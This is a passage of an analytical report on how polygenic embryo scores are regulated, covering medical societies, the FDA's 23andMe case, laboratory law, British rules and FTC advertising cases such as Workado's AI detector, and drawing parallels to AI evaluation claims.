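| Type 1 diabetes, couple with an affected child | 4.45% | 2.24% | 50% | 45 |
| Schizophrenia, one parent affected | 7.95% | 6.43% | 19% | 66 |
| Coronary artery disease, avoiding only the top 10% of scores | 8.3% | 7.91% | 5% | 256 |
| Type 2 diabetes, average couple with five embryos | 19.9% | 14.2% | 29% | 18 |

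The couple with a diabetic child have five embryos, and their own diabetes scores are in the top 5% and top 15% of the population. The diabetes score explains 25% of the variation in liability to the disease. The schizophrenia score explains only 7%, and the couple in that case can expect four embryos on average. In both cases, half of all transfers lead to a birth.

The type 2 diabetes row also assumes that half of transfers succeed. Its prevalence and R² of 0.21 come from the paper behind Herasight's calculator. If every transfer succeeded, the risk would fall to 10.4%, a relative reduction of 48%, which is close to Herasight's figure of 47%. Failed transfers therefore cut the expected reduction by about two fifths, to almost 6 percentage points. If Herasight's R² is right, that is still a worthwhile benefit for an average couple.

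The heart disease row supports one of ESHRE's objections, that parents gain little by only excluding the embryos with very high scores. They gain more by choosing the embryo with the lowest score.

Klausner and colleagues call such results a crude approximation, and their model handles one disease at a time. But companies sell scores for many diseases, and the embryo with the lowest risk of diabetes will often not have the lowest risk of schizophrenia. A couple weighing several diseases will usually gain less on each one than the table suggests.

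### Sisters and embryos at a Chinese hospital

In September 2026, researchers at a fertility hospital in Changsha published *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, which tested breast cancer scores on families and then on real embryos. They first recruited 74 breast cancer patients and 110 unaffected women from families in which one sister had had the disease and another had not. Each unaffected sister had to be older than the patient had been at diagnosis, so that she had had time to develop the disease.

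The best of three scores reached an AUROC of 0.60, with a 95% range of 0.52 to 0.68. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen unaffected woman, and random guessing would give 0.50. The score did better at the extreme. Women in the top tenth had about four times the odds of breast cancer of the other women in the sample, with a range of 1.73 to 9.56. The abstract gives a narrower range, 1.55 to 6.33, which fits the result for the top fifth and is probably a mistake. Because the women in the top tenth were compared with the rest of the sample rather than with their own sisters, the result is not a pure test of differences within families.

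The researchers then applied the score to 1,722 embryos from 310 IVF cycles. The couples had come to the hospital between 2021 and 2024 to avoid single-gene diseases, so the embryos' DNA data already existed. A couple's embryos typically spanned about 25 percentile points. The difference of 10 to 12 points between choosing by score and choosing by appearance comes from a simulation on these embryos. It was 10 points when the researchers also excluded embryos with abnormal chromosomes.

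In the sister sample, the odds of breast cancer rose by a factor of 1.40 with the score. If that factor is per standard deviation, as is conventional, the odds are about 8% lower at the 40th percentile than at the 50th. The researchers warned against treating their results as support for routine use.

These couples also had more embryos to choose from than most. About 55% of the cycles for single-gene diseases produced at least three embryos fit for transfer, compared with 28% of the hospital's cycles with chromosome screening (PGT-A). High-risk parents had fewer low-risk embryos to choose from. When both parents scored in the top fifth, 71% of their embryos did too, and fewer than 2% scored in the bottom fifth.

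### Embryo scores judged as a screening test

Polyakov, Amor and colleagues (2022), a Melbourne group that includes fertility doctors, asked in *Polygenic risk score for embryo selection* whether embryo scores would qualify as a medical screening test. They used a standard framework with four criteria. They found analytic validity possibly acceptable, pending more research, and clinical validity unlikely. They considered clinical utility highly questionable and thought that no acceptable study could demonstrate it. On the fourth criterion, ethical, legal and social effects, they concluded that the practice could not be justified.

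Their main argument on clinical validity is again that environments change. This is a good reason to expect the scores to lose accuracy, but Polyakov and colleagues do not estimate how much. A large loss would make the scores worthless, while a small one would only reduce the gains in the table above.

Polyakov and colleagues also compared the scores with the embryo's sex, which costs nothing extra to learn. Of the diseases on one seller's list, six are more common in men and only two in women, so parents could lower most of the risks by choosing a girl. They think an embryo's sex probably affects these risks more than its score does. They also object to sellers who measure the benefit as the gap between the best and worst embryos, as Nucleus later did with its figure of 14 IQ points. They describe the first published case, in which all five embryos had an elevated risk of breast cancer and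 the parents decided to transfer none of them.

*Want a tall, smart child?* (Polyakov, February 2026), written for general readers, repeated the group's conclusion and put the modeled benefit at perhaps a few IQ points and 1 to 3 centimeters of height.

### The defenders' case and the societies' reply

Polyakov and colleagues concede that the scores add no physical risk for a woman who is already having IVF and an embryo biopsy for another reason. The case for offering them is easiest to make for her. She must choose one of several embryos, usually by appearance, and in the Changsha study appearance had no significant link to the breast cancer score. Even a weak forecast could improve on a choice that ignores disease risk.

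Defenders base their scientific case on comparisons between siblings. Tellier, Eccles and colleagues, several of whom worked for the seller Genomic Prediction, argue in *Embryo Screening for Polygenic Disease Risk* (2021) that scores can show which of two people has the lower risk, even when they are siblings. Herasight and Cordogan and colleagues have since published sibling tests of their own companies' scores. Cohn and colleagues cite 14 papers that report evidence of clinical validity or utility. In one, employees and shareholders of a seller point to risk reductions of more than 50% for several diseases, and of 72% for type 1 diabetes in high-risk families.

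The ethical case rests on parents' right to information. Some papers in Cohn and colleagues' review argue that fully informed parents should be free to decide. Others appeal to procreative beneficence, the principle that parents should choose the child who can expect the best life, given the information available. The philosopher Julian Savulescu, who introduced that principle, co-wrote the Melbourne assessment, so a person can accept the principle and still oppose selling today's scores.

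Defenders can also object that the societies' standard is impossible to meet. If proof requires following selected children into old age, no score for an adult disease could meet the standard for half a century, and by then the score would be obsolete. Regulators do not always wait for long-term outcomes. They approve some drugs because they lower blood pressure, before anyone has measured how many heart attacks the drugs prevent.

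Tellier and others wrote a letter against the European geneticists' statement. The geneticists' response, *Reply to Letter by Tellier et al* (Forzano, Antonova and colleagues, 2022), accepted that scores might pick out some outliers among a couple's embryos, but argued that the usual differences are too small for a useful ranking. It also rejected the letter's comparison of the reduction in risk to that from testing for single-gene diseases, because a child born from an embryo with a low score can still develop the disease.

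*Polygenic risk scores in clinical applications*, a 2026 review, further weakens the sibling evidence. It reports that scores built in different ways rank the same embryos very differently. Two scores can do equally well on average across thousands of sibling pairs and still disagree about which of five embryos is best. So parents might choose a different embryo if they bought from a different company.

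ASRM agrees that parents' choices deserve respect but denies that autonomy alone can justify widespread use of an unsettled technology. Polyakov and colleagues add that one-sided information undermines autonomy, because parents may make choices they would reject if they knew more. That argument supports giving parents honest information more directly than withholding the test. Grebe and colleagues describe what honest information would require, including absolute risks in every report and counseling before and after the test. Ideally the counselor would be independent, but most IVF clinics rely on counselors who work for the testing laboratories or on remote services.

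Grebe and colleagues also offer a partial answer to the objection about waiting. Researchers can validate some parts of the process now, such as whether the laboratory reads the embryo's DNA correctly. Type 1 diabetes often begins in childhood, so a trial might take only about ten years. To detect a fall in risk from 0.34% to 0.22% at the usual levels of significance and power, it would need about 31,000 children in each group. For a fall from 4.45% to 2.24%, as in the couple with a diabetic child, about 1,000 per group would be enough. Both figures are underestimates, because they use lifetime risks and a ten-year trial would miss later cases. A trial in high-risk families is therefore conceivable, and those families also stand to gain most. For diseases of middle age, sibling studies are the only evidence that could arrive within a few years, and only ACMG says plainly that they have some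 value as evidence.

### What a society can and cannot enforce

A society's statement affects doctors mainly through the standard of care. In a malpractice case, a court asks what a reasonably careful doctor would have done, and expert witnesses often cite professional guidance. A clinic that sold embryo scores against ASRM's advice might have to explain why. But ASRM says its opinion is not the only approved standard of practice, and ACMG says following its statement is completely voluntary.

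The societies' statements also influence insurers, which often refuse to pay for tests they regard as experimental. According to ASRM, insurance does not cover polygenic embryo screening, but this does little to stop sales because the companies charge parents directly.

Clinics have more leverage because a company cannot take cells from an embryo or transfer it to the womb. Grebe and colleagues say that doctors may decline to offer the test. But parents can get around a refusal by having the clinic test for chromosome abnormalities and sending the data to a company, as Nucleus's first customers did. Polyakov notes that no Australian company offers the scores, but Australian parents can send samples or data overseas. Patients may then bring the clinic a ranking of their embryos that it did not order and does not trust.

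Doctors do not always follow such advice either. Grebe and colleagues report that fertility specialists widely use PGT-A, the chromosome test, although nobody has clinically validated it and the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists does not recommend it for routine use. Tellier and others argued for polygenic scores by pointing to the popularity of genetic screening in IVF. Forzano and colleagues replied that using one inadequately tested screen does not justify adding another.

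No medical society can stop a company from selling embryo scores to parents. Grebe and colleagues warn that American laboratories may market reproductive tests that the wider medical community considers unvalidated, and that buyers may wrongly assume someone has vetted the tests. Federal laboratory rules allow such marketing. Britain's fertility regulator, by contrast, permits embryo testing only for single-gene conditions and chromosome problems, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Polygenic scores and PGT-P*. A state can also give a professional society some legal power. ASRM reports that Tennessee now requires fertility clinics to belong to the Society for Assisted Reproductive Technology, an ASRM affiliate, to be certified. The society's membership rules could in principle bind clinics there, but not a software company that only analyzes data.

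### No equivalent profession in AI

AI evaluation has no counterpart to these societies. No professional body licenses the people who test AI systems or sets a standard of care that a court could use to judge their work. Computer scientists have associations with codes of ethics, but a person can run and publish an evaluation without belonging to one. An evaluator who reports a misleading score may still lose credibility or a job.

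An embryo-screening company needs a doctor at two points, and that doctor owes a duty to the patient. An AI developer, by contrast, can test its own model and publish the score without any outside professional's consent. When it hires an outside tester, the tester's contract is with the developer, not with the businesses that will rely on the result.

The closest substitutes are the guides to sound testing from NIST and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They advise evaluators on how to run a test, but do not tell buyers that a kind of claim is too poorly supported to act on, as ASRM told doctors about embryo scores. Individual researchers often make such judgements about benchmarks, but hospitals, banks and schools have no professional obligation to consider them when buying AI systems.

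## 23andMe, the FDA and the limits of review before sale

Unlike medical societies, the Food and Drug Administration can keep a genetic test off the market until the seller has proved its claims, but only if the test legally counts as a medical device. In 2013 the agency used this power against 23andMe, a California company that sold health reports based on customers' saliva. Before it could sell some of the reports again, 23andMe had to show that they were accurate and that customers understood them, but no seller of embryo scores has had to do the same.

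### The order to stop selling

On November 22, 2013, the FDA told 23andMe to stop marketing its Personal Genome Service immediately. According to FDA's *Warning Letter* (2013), the company's website offered reports on 254 diseases and conditions and called the service a "first step in prevention". That wording mattered legally because a product is a medical device if the seller intends it to diagnose or prevent disease, and the agency inferred the intention from the marketing. Nucleus Genomics later promoted its embryo scores as preventive medicine too.

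The FDA worried most about errors in the reports on drug response and on BRCA, the genes behind many inherited breast and ovarian cancers. A false positive for BRCA could lead a woman to have unnecessary preventive surgery, and a false negative could leave a real risk undetected. A customer who relied on a wrong result for the blood thinner warfarin might change the dose and suffer a clot or a bleed. The agency presented these as possible harms and cited no injured customer.

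The FDA also complained that it had no assurance that 23andMe had validated the service, either analytically or clinically, after selling it for more than five years. The company applied for clearance of several reports in 2012 but did not supply the further information that the FDA requested, despite more than 14 meetings and hundreds of emails. In January 2013 it said it was still completing some validation studies and planning others. It then stopped communicating with the FDA in May and launched television commercials.

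The FDA gave 23andMe 15 working days to respond and mentioned seizure, injunction and fines as possible actions. Three days later 23andMe (2013) acknowledged that it had not met the agency's expectations on timing and communication, but it did not concede that any report was wrong. It then stopped selling health reports to new customers.

### What 23andMe had to prove

23andMe returned in October 2015 with reports that tell adults whether they carry a gene for a recessive disease such as Bloom syndrome, according to its own timeline. On April 6, 2017, the FDA first authorized the company to report customers' own risk of disease, for ten conditions including Parkinson's and late-onset Alzheimer's. The review took about nine months, although the law allows 120 days.

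The FDA's *Classification of the Genetic Health Risk Assessment System* (2017) sets the conditions for these reports and any similar product. For every variant and every genotype, the test must agree with a reference method at least 99% of the time. The company must check common genotypes in at least 20 samples each, and some rare ones in as few as three. With 20 samples, a single error fails the test. Even if all 20 readings are correct, the true accuracy could be as low as about 83%, and the FDA acknowledged that perfect results in such studies can be very uncertain.

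The standard for predicting disease is looser. Let p be a person's risk before the test and R the risk after it. The likelihood ratio, LR, is how much more common the test result is among people who get the disease than among people who do not. Then

R / (1 − R) = LR × p / (1 − p)

The FDA requires the whole 95% range for the likelihood ratio (LR) to lie above 1. An LR of 1.5 raises a 10% risk to 14.3%. An LR of 1.05 would raise it only to 10.4%, but would still meet the minimum if the studies were large enough. According to RAPS (2017), a professional society for regulatory staff, the evidence for the ten conditions came from published research that linked the variants to disease. The FDA did not require a trial showing that customers became healthier, the kind of proof that the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics regards as the gold standard for embryo scores.

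The FDA also required 23andMe to test how well untrained people of varied ages and education understood its reports under a time limit. At least 90% of answers had to be correct on each main concept, such as what the results mean and what the test cannot show. The FDA thus made the seller measure customers' understanding, whereas the National Advertising Division judges what buyers are likely to infer from an advertisement. A similar study could show how many of Nucleus's customers mistake its 14-point gap between the best and worst embryos for a 14-point gain.

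Embryo scores do not qualify for this category because the FDA excluded prenatal testing, which presumably includes embryos, and limited the category to specific variants. Some disease scores might still meet the standard for prediction. In the Changsha study of breast cancer, for example, the 95% range for the odds ratio among women in the top tenth of scores began at 1.73. The accuracy standard would be harder to meet, because laboratories work from a few cells and a score can combine thousands of variants or more. Checking each variant in 20 samples would be impractical, so the FDA would need a standard for the score as a whole.

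The FDA later loosened the process so that a company needs only one review before adding similar reports. According to RAPS, one objector warned that this would not keep scientifically invalid tests off the market, and the agency replied that its conditions were sufficient. The FDA also authorized a report on selected BRCA variants and a consumer test for genes that affect drug response, the two uses that had worried it most in 2013.

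### The rule that would have covered embryo scores

23andMe mailed saliva kits directly to consumers, but parents usually get embryo scores through a clinic, which sends cells to a laboratory. The laboratory runs a test of its own design, which regulators call a laboratory-developed test. Papagiannopoulos, in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, traces the FDA's hands-off approach to such tests to 1976, when Congress gave the agency broad powers over medical devices. At the time, hospital laboratories made mostly simple tests in small numbers, and the FDA chose not to enforce the device rules against them. Commercial laboratories later sold complex genetic tests nationwide under the same policy.

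On May 6, 2024, the FDA issued a rule to end its policy of generally not enforcing device requirements for tests made by the laboratories that run them. The rule added ten words to a definition so that a test would count as a device even when a laboratory made it. The agency estimated that this would initially affect about 79,000 tests at 1,181 laboratories. It planned to phase in the requirements over four years and not to require review of most existing tests. Genomic Prediction and Orchid, which already sold embryo scores, might therefore have avoided review, but Nucleus Embryo launched in 2025, too late to count as an existing test. Even for new tests, review before sale would not have begun until 2027 at the earliest, too late to affect the subway campaign.

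An association of laboratories and an association of molecular pathologists sued. On March 31, 2025, federal judge Sean Jordan in Texas struck down the rule. He held that a device is a physical object, while a laboratory test is a professional service. He reasoned that a radiologist uses a device to read an x-ray, but the reading is not itself a device. He also found that Congress had assigned laboratory testing to a separate law. The FDA had argued that the two laws complement each other, because the laboratory law governs how well laboratories perform tests and the device law governs whether a test's design gives clinically valid results.

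The government did not appeal, and the FDA removed the ten words on September 19, 2025. Papagiannopoulos concludes that the agency would need new legislation to regulate these tests as devices.

The ruling may not protect every seller of embryo scores. The judge defined a laboratory-developed test as the work of a single laboratory, ordered by a physician, and did not explain what happens when more than one company develops a test. Nucleus, for example, at first scored embryos using Genomic Prediction's data. According to *Oversight of Laboratory Developed Tests One Year After ACLA v. FDA* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, the FDA still claims authority over software that interprets medical information for clinical use. The agency could try to regulate Nucleus's disease scores on that ground. Its case would be weaker for the height and IQ scores, which attract the most criticism, because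 height and IQ are not diseases. Arnold & Porter expects the FDA to take few such cases and to concentrate on serious public health problems such as misdiagnosis.

### What laboratory certification leaves out

A separate law, the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA), regulates laboratories that test human specimens for clinical purposes. Each laboratory needs a certificate from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal health insurance agency, or accreditation from a body that CMS has approved. Inspectors visit regularly, and the laboratory must employ qualified staff, run quality controls and pass proficiency tests several times a year.

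These checks mainly concern analytic validity. They can give parents some confidence that a laboratory reads DNA consistently, but CLIA does not address whether the result predicts a disease. A company can truthfully advertise that it uses a CLIA-certified laboratory even if its diabetes score is worthless.

New York goes further by requiring its own permit for laboratories that test specimens from the state. Its health department also reviews the analytic and clinical validity of certain tests before a laboratory may use them. The FDA trusted this process enough to plan an exemption for New York-approved tests in the 2024 rule. Nucleus reportedly could not offer its embryo service in New York when it advertised in the subway, possibly because it lacked a permit. The permit system covers testing but not advertising, so New Yorkers could see advertisements for a service they would have to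 buy elsewhere.

A bill in Congress would add a clinical validity requirement to the federal law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Enhancing Clinical Laboratory Innovation and Access Act of 2026* (2026) would keep laboratory-developed tests outside device law but require each to have "a reasonable assurance of analytical and clinical validity". The laboratory would have to document its evidence, which could consist of clinical studies or case histories. It could ask an approved third party to confirm that the test meets the standard, but would not have to. The bill would also create a public database of test performance and validation, according to *New Legislation Clarifies CMS Authority Over Laboratory Developed Tests* (2026), a summary by the pathologists' society ASCP.

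| Scheme | Does the test read DNA correctly? | Does the result predict disease? | Who judges the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA conditions for reports like 23andMe's | At least 99% agreement for each variant | Risk must be reliably above average | The FDA, in one review per company |
| CLIA certification | Quality controls, proficiency tests, inspections | Not covered | Inspectors, for the laboratory's work only |
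| New York review | Covered | Covered | The state health department |
| Proposed federal bill | Laboratory sets and supports its own specifications | Laboratory documents its own evidence | The laboratory, with optional third-party confirmation |

The database could help outsiders more than the validity standard would, because they could compare a seller's evidence with its advertising. But the bill's definition of clinical use covers disease, impairment and health, so an IQ score might fall outside it. The bill is also unlikely to pass. In June 2026 it had no cosponsors and no Senate version, and its sponsor, Neal Dunn, was due to retire at the end of the year, according to Discoveries in Health Policy (2026), a policy blog. It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

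### Britain's list of permitted conditions

In Britain, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority licenses fertility clinics and decides which inherited conditions they may test embryos for. It considers how serious each condition is, and it does not permit testing with polygenic scores for diabetes or IQ. An American seller could in principle satisfy the FDA with better evidence, but even a perfectly accurate score would not allow a British clinic to rank embryos by diabetes risk or IQ.

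Published accounts differ on how Britain regulates polygenic embryo selection. Martschenko and Trejo, in *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits*, write that Britain has banned it outright, though with loopholes. Smolarczyk, Szeliga and colleagues (2025), in *Foretelling the Future*, list Britain among the countries that have yet to create a framework for it. Both are partly right, because Britain has no rules written specifically for polygenic scores, but its clinics may test only for permitted purposes.

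The loophole exists because a company can calculate the score from data alone. A British clinic may lawfully test embryos for a single-gene disease or for chromosome problems, and patients can then obtain the data and send them to a company abroad for scoring. In December 2025 the Guardian reported that couples were doing this to rank embryos by IQ, height and health. The regulator can discipline a clinic but has little power over an American company that does not handle the embryos.

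### Medical AI and general models

The FDA reviews AI sold for medical purposes. It has authorized more than a thousand AI-enabled devices, most of them for reading medical images. As with 23andMe, whether a product needs review depends on the seller's intended use. Arnold & Porter notes that the agency looks at how the company designs, describes and markets the software. Papagiannopoulos warns that companies could use the 2025 ruling to challenge this authority too, by arguing that clinical AI is part of a professional service.

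A general-purpose AI model needs no clearance from the FDA or any other American agency before release, even though many people ask such models about their symptoms. California's law on frontier AI safety requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks but not to obtain approval. A developer can therefore advertise a high score on a benchmark of medical questions without the evidence the FDA would want for a diagnostic product. Such advertising could at some point imply a medical use, but developers can reduce that risk by telling users to consult a doctor.

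A regulator can let a product onto the market under supervision, as a middle course between full review and none. For example, a state could let an AI system prescribe acne creams without a doctor's visit, under oversight that loosens in stages. A physician might approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review the system's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then check only a regular sample.

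A stage in which physicians find no serious errors only sets an upper limit on the true error rate. That limit is 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. Those rates may be tolerable for an acne cream but would be alarming for warfarin. The calculation assumes that physicians notice the errors, and people who approve a long run of good decisions may start to check less carefully.

This approach suits prescribing because errors can come to light within days or weeks. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine's advice to confine embryo scores to supervised research is similar, but a physician who reviews the choice of an embryo cannot see whether a diabetes forecast was right. Results could justify loosening oversight only for diseases that appear in childhood, such as type 1 diabetes.

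### Whether proof should come before sale

The 23andMe case supports review before sale because the company sold reports for years without finishing its validation studies, and had a strong reason to produce the evidence only once it could no longer sell them. The FDA also made it publish accuracy data on a public web page, where competitors and critics could examine them. Parents arguably need this protection more than 23andMe's customers did. An adult can ask a doctor to repeat a worrying BRCA test, but parents choose an embryo once and may never learn whether the score misled them. A refund or lawsuit afterwards is therefore a poor substitute for evidence beforehand. Martschenko and Trejo add that embryo-screening companies face little compulsion to disclose which studies their scores rest on.

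Opponents argue that review before sale can do harm. AABB's *FDA Formally Vacates LDT Final Rule* (2025), a notice from an association for blood banks and cell therapies, argued that the 2024 rule could have burdened laboratories, stifled innovation and harmed patient care. The FDA itself expected some laboratories to raise prices or spend less on new tests. The lightly regulated system has also produced good tests, including the BRCA tests that doctors now use as standard care.

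The agency's own figures support the rule, though not decisively. FDA's *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests; Implementation of Vacatur* (2025) estimates that withdrawing it loses about $3.7 billion a year in benefits and saves about $1.4 billion. The plausible ranges are wide, from $1.0 to $11.8 billion for the lost benefits and from $0.7 to $3.9 billion for the savings. The estimates also exclude effects on innovation, one of the opponents' main concerns.

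The harder problem for embryo scores is choosing the standard. If the FDA demanded proof of better health, review would in effect ban the scores for decades. If it accepted any risk reliably above average, as it did for 23andMe, a company could advertise federal authorization for a score that makes almost no difference to a child. The requirements on accuracy and comprehension would transfer better, because a company could find out within months whether its laboratory reads embryos correctly and whether parents understand the absolute change in risk.

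Evidence about general AI models is quicker to collect but goes out of date sooner. Leading models can have successors within weeks, so the developer would often have replaced the product before a nine-month review like 23andMe's ended. A general model also has more uses than a reviewer could test, far more than the 254 reports on 23andMe's website. Review before sale is more practical for a narrow product with a fixed purpose, such as software that reads one kind of scan.

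## The Federal Trade Commission on DNA tests and an AI text detector

Unlike the FDA, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts only after a product is on sale. It has brought cases under Section 5 of the FTC Act against two sellers of DNA-based products, GeneLink and CRI Genetics, and against Workado, which sold an AI tool for detecting AI-written text.

### How the FTC reads an advertisement

Section 5 prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". In a policy statement, the FTC (1983) explained that a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people who are acting reasonably and is material, which means likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC does not need to show that an advertisement actually fooled a customer.

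The FTC judges an advertisement by its overall impression. Accurate text further down may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. If an advertisement has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. Nucleus Genomics' figure of "up to 14 IQ points" is open to this objection, because a parent could reasonably mistake the gap between embryos for the gain to expect from screening.

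What counts as reasonable depends on the audience. The FTC expects doctors to read a drug advertisement with a doctor's knowledge and recognizes that terminally ill people may be especially susceptible to exaggerated promises of a cure. It could plausibly make a similar allowance for IVF patients, while expecting a bank's software buyers to read a benchmark chart more critically.

The materiality of claims about predictive power is rarely in doubt, because the FTC presumes that express claims are material and usually presumes the same of claims about health or how well a product works.

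The FTC generally ignores puffery that ordinary buyers do not take seriously, but context can turn vague praise into a factual claim. A company that sold television antennas argued that "electronic miracle" was puffery. The FTC disagreed because the phrase appeared among grossly exaggerated claims and made them more believable. Nucleus's slogan "Have your best baby" could likewise be treated as a factual claim.

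The FTC is also slower to act when a product is cheap, easy to judge and often repurchased, because a seller who disappoints such customers will lose them. A $6,000 embryo test has none of these features. A monthly subscription to an AI model has some, although users may not notice errors in subjects they don't know well.

### The evidence an advertiser must already have

Advertisers must have evidence for a claim before they make it, which the FTC calls a "reasonable basis". According to *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a legal commentary, the FTC warned in a 1972 case involving Pfizer that an unsupported claim breaks the law even if it is true. The FTC (1984) later explained that such claims are unlawful because buyers assume a company has grounds for the facts it states, and would rely on those facts less if they knew it had none.

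This rule lets the FTC police claims about the distant future, because the agency can ask now what evidence the seller had when the advertisement ran. Later studies do not excuse the seller, though the FTC may consider them when deciding whether to bring a case or how strict an order to seek. Nucleus released its sibling tests four months after it began selling embryo scores, so an investigator would want to know which results it already had when sales began.

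If an advertisement mentions a level of proof, as in "tests prove", the seller must have at least that much. A developer that advertises a benchmark score must therefore hold a test result that supports it. In other cases the FTC weighs six factors:

- the type of claim
- the product
- the consequences if the claim is false
- the benefits if it is true
- the cost of obtaining evidence
- the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable

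For embryo scores, these factors conflict. The harm from a false claim favors a strict standard, but the cost of a decades-long trial favors a looser one. The medical societies have not agreed on a substitute for such a trial.

### GeneLink's supplements

The FTC announced its first case against a seller of personalized genomics in January 2014, about six weeks after the FDA ordered 23andMe to stop marketing its health reports. GeneLink and its former subsidiary foru International took DNA from customers' cheek swabs and sold them nutritional supplements and a skin serum, supposedly matched to their genes. Each product cost more than $100 a month. According to the FTC, the companies claimed the supplements could compensate for genetic disadvantages, and used testimonials to suggest the supplements could treat diabetes, heart disease and insomnia.

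Two of the commissioners, Ramirez and Brill (2014), wrote in *Statement of Chairwoman Edith Ramirez and Commissioner Julie Brill* that such claims needed randomized controlled trials, in which chance decides who receives the product. They relied on the advice of experts in genetics and nutrition. GeneLink and foru had no valid trials. Carolyn Hann, the FTC's lead attorney, said GeneLink's claims "got ahead of the science", according to Scientific American's *After 23andMe, Another Personal Genetics Firm Is Charged with False Advertising*.

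The companies settled. Under the orders, they may not claim that a product treats or prevents disease by acting on a customer's genes unless at least two well-controlled trials, run independently by different researchers, support the claim. If a claim concerns people with a particular genetic variant, the trial participants must have that variant. The FTC announced no payment, but each later violation could cost up to $16,000. The companies also had to accept outside audits of their data security every other year for 20 years, because the FTC alleged that they had failed to protect the personal information of nearly 30,000 customers.

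The dispute was about what the supplements did, so the FTC did not have to decide whether GeneLink's DNA assessment predicted anything. The part of the order most relevant to embryo scores is the rule on genetic variants, which requires evidence from the kind of people the claim is about.

### CRI Genetics and fifty generations of ancestors

In 2023 the FTC and California's attorney general jointly sued CRI Genetics, a California company that had sold reports on ancestry and health traits since at least 2017. According to the FTC, CRI had claimed that its reports would show, with over 90% accuracy, exactly where customers' relatives came from and when they lived there, going back more than 50 generations. It had also claimed to be more accurate than AncestryDNA and 23andMe.

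Fifty generations is well over a thousand years. A family tree has 2⁵⁰ places at that distance, or about a quadrillion, so the same people must fill many of them. But a person inherits DNA from that generation in only a few thousand pieces, so most lines of descent have left nothing for a test to find.

In guidance drawing lessons from the case, the FTC described ancestry testing as "an estimation of ancestry, not a precise science". Companies compare a customer's DNA with their own reference collections, and the margin of error varies. The guidance also cites CRI's claim of "accuracy greater than 99.9%". A laboratory may well read individual variants that accurately, but this analytic validity does not make the inference about ancestors equally reliable.

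The complaint also alleged that CRI posted fake customer reviews, falsely said that its algorithm was patented, and ran review sites that looked independent but rated its own tests. These allegations were easier to prove than those about genetics, and their inclusion makes it harder to know whether the challenge to CRI's accuracy claims would have succeeded on its own.

CRI paid a $700,000 civil penalty to California. It did not admit the violations and had to notify consumers, according to Arnold & Porter's *DNA Testing Provider Settles FTC and California Attorney General Deception Claims* (2023). The order also forbids CRI from making misrepresentations in the sale of any DNA test.

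### Workado's 98% detector

Workado, formerly Content at Scale AI, sold a tool that it advertised as 98% accurate at telling whether a person or an AI system had written a text. In October 2023, the company's website described the detector as "[t]rained on online blogs, wikipedia, essays, and more", according to Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends* (2025).

The FTC gave a different account in April 2025. Its complaint alleged that Workado had neither trained the model behind its detector nor tested it on the marketing copy and other plain writing that customers usually submitted. CyberScoop reported that Workado had taken the model from Hugging Face, a public repository of AI models. The model's developers had trained it on abstracts of scholarly articles. Workado relied on test results that these developers had published online, but the FTC alleged that those results contradicted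 the company's advertising. The FTC put the accuracy on general-purpose text at 53% and called the detector no better than a coin toss.

Accounts of the 53% figure differ. Truth in Advertising describes it as the share of AI-written texts that the model identified, and Inside Global Tech's *AI Content Detection Company Settles FTC Allegations of Misrepresentations* (2025) also ties it to AI-generated text. If they are right, the overall accuracy also depends on how often the detector wrongly flagged human writing as AI-generated. If it never did, it would be right about 77% of the time on an even mix of human and AI texts, which is better than a coin toss but far below 98%.

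A trial on 20 ordinary blog posts would almost certainly have revealed the problem to Workado. A detector that is right 53% of the time would classify at least 19 of 20 texts correctly less than once in 10,000 such trials.

Even a true figure of 98% could mislead. Suppose a teacher checks 1,000 essays, of which 100 are AI-written, and the detector errs on 2% of each kind. It will flag 98 AI-written essays and 18 human-written ones, so about one in six flagged essays will be human-written. A teacher might take "98% accurate" to mean that 98% of flagged essays are AI-written. If that reading is reasonable, the advertisement implies that claim, and Workado would need evidence for it too.

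The FTC approved the final order 3–0. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* (2025) gives the approval date as August 28, 2025. According to the FTC, Workado may not advertise how well its detection products work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" at the time. It must keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and file compliance reports for four years. The FTC announced no payment, though later violations could cost up to $53,088 each.

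### Scientific evidence and other evidence

For most health claims, the FTC asks for "competent and reliable scientific evidence". Qualified people must conduct and evaluate the research objectively, using procedures "generally accepted in the profession to yield accurate and reliable results" (quoted in NutraIngredients-USA, *CRN objects to 2 clinical trials standard*, 2014). The Workado order omits the word "scientific" from this standard.

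| Company and claim | Evidence its order requires | Payment announced |
|---|---|---|
| GeneLink: a product treats or prevents disease by acting on genes | At least two well-controlled trials | None |
| GeneLink: other gene-based health benefits | Competent and reliable scientific evidence | None |
| CRI Genetics: its DNA reports are accurate | No fixed amount, but no misrepresentation | $700,000 to California |
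| Workado: its detector is accurate | Competent and reliable evidence | None |

The difference in wording may matter less than the lack of an AI profession with accepted procedures that the FTC could use as a standard. Workado had no test of its own, so the FTC did not have to decide which texts such a test should include, how long they should be or which AI models should have written them.

Disease scores would probably fall under the scientific standard. An IQ score is harder to place, since its seller can present it as information about a trait rather than a health benefit. But the FTC would still expect scientific support if buyers reasonably took the advertisement to promise it, and citing a validation study on 40,000 siblings encourages buyers to read it that way.

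### Selling a prediction beyond its data

Workado's model may have worked well on academic abstracts, but Workado misled customers by selling it for all kinds of writing and implying that it had trained the model on them. A polygenic score built from data on people of European ancestry can mislead in the same way if a company sells it to everyone with a single accuracy figure.

A seller can avoid this fault without collecting new data. Workado could have advertised its detector as a tool for academic abstracts, and an embryo-screening company can publish separate figures for each ancestry, as Herasight did for diabetes. The disclosure must be prominent, because the FTC does not let sellers correct a misleading headline in fine print.

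### Other AI cases and a change of policy

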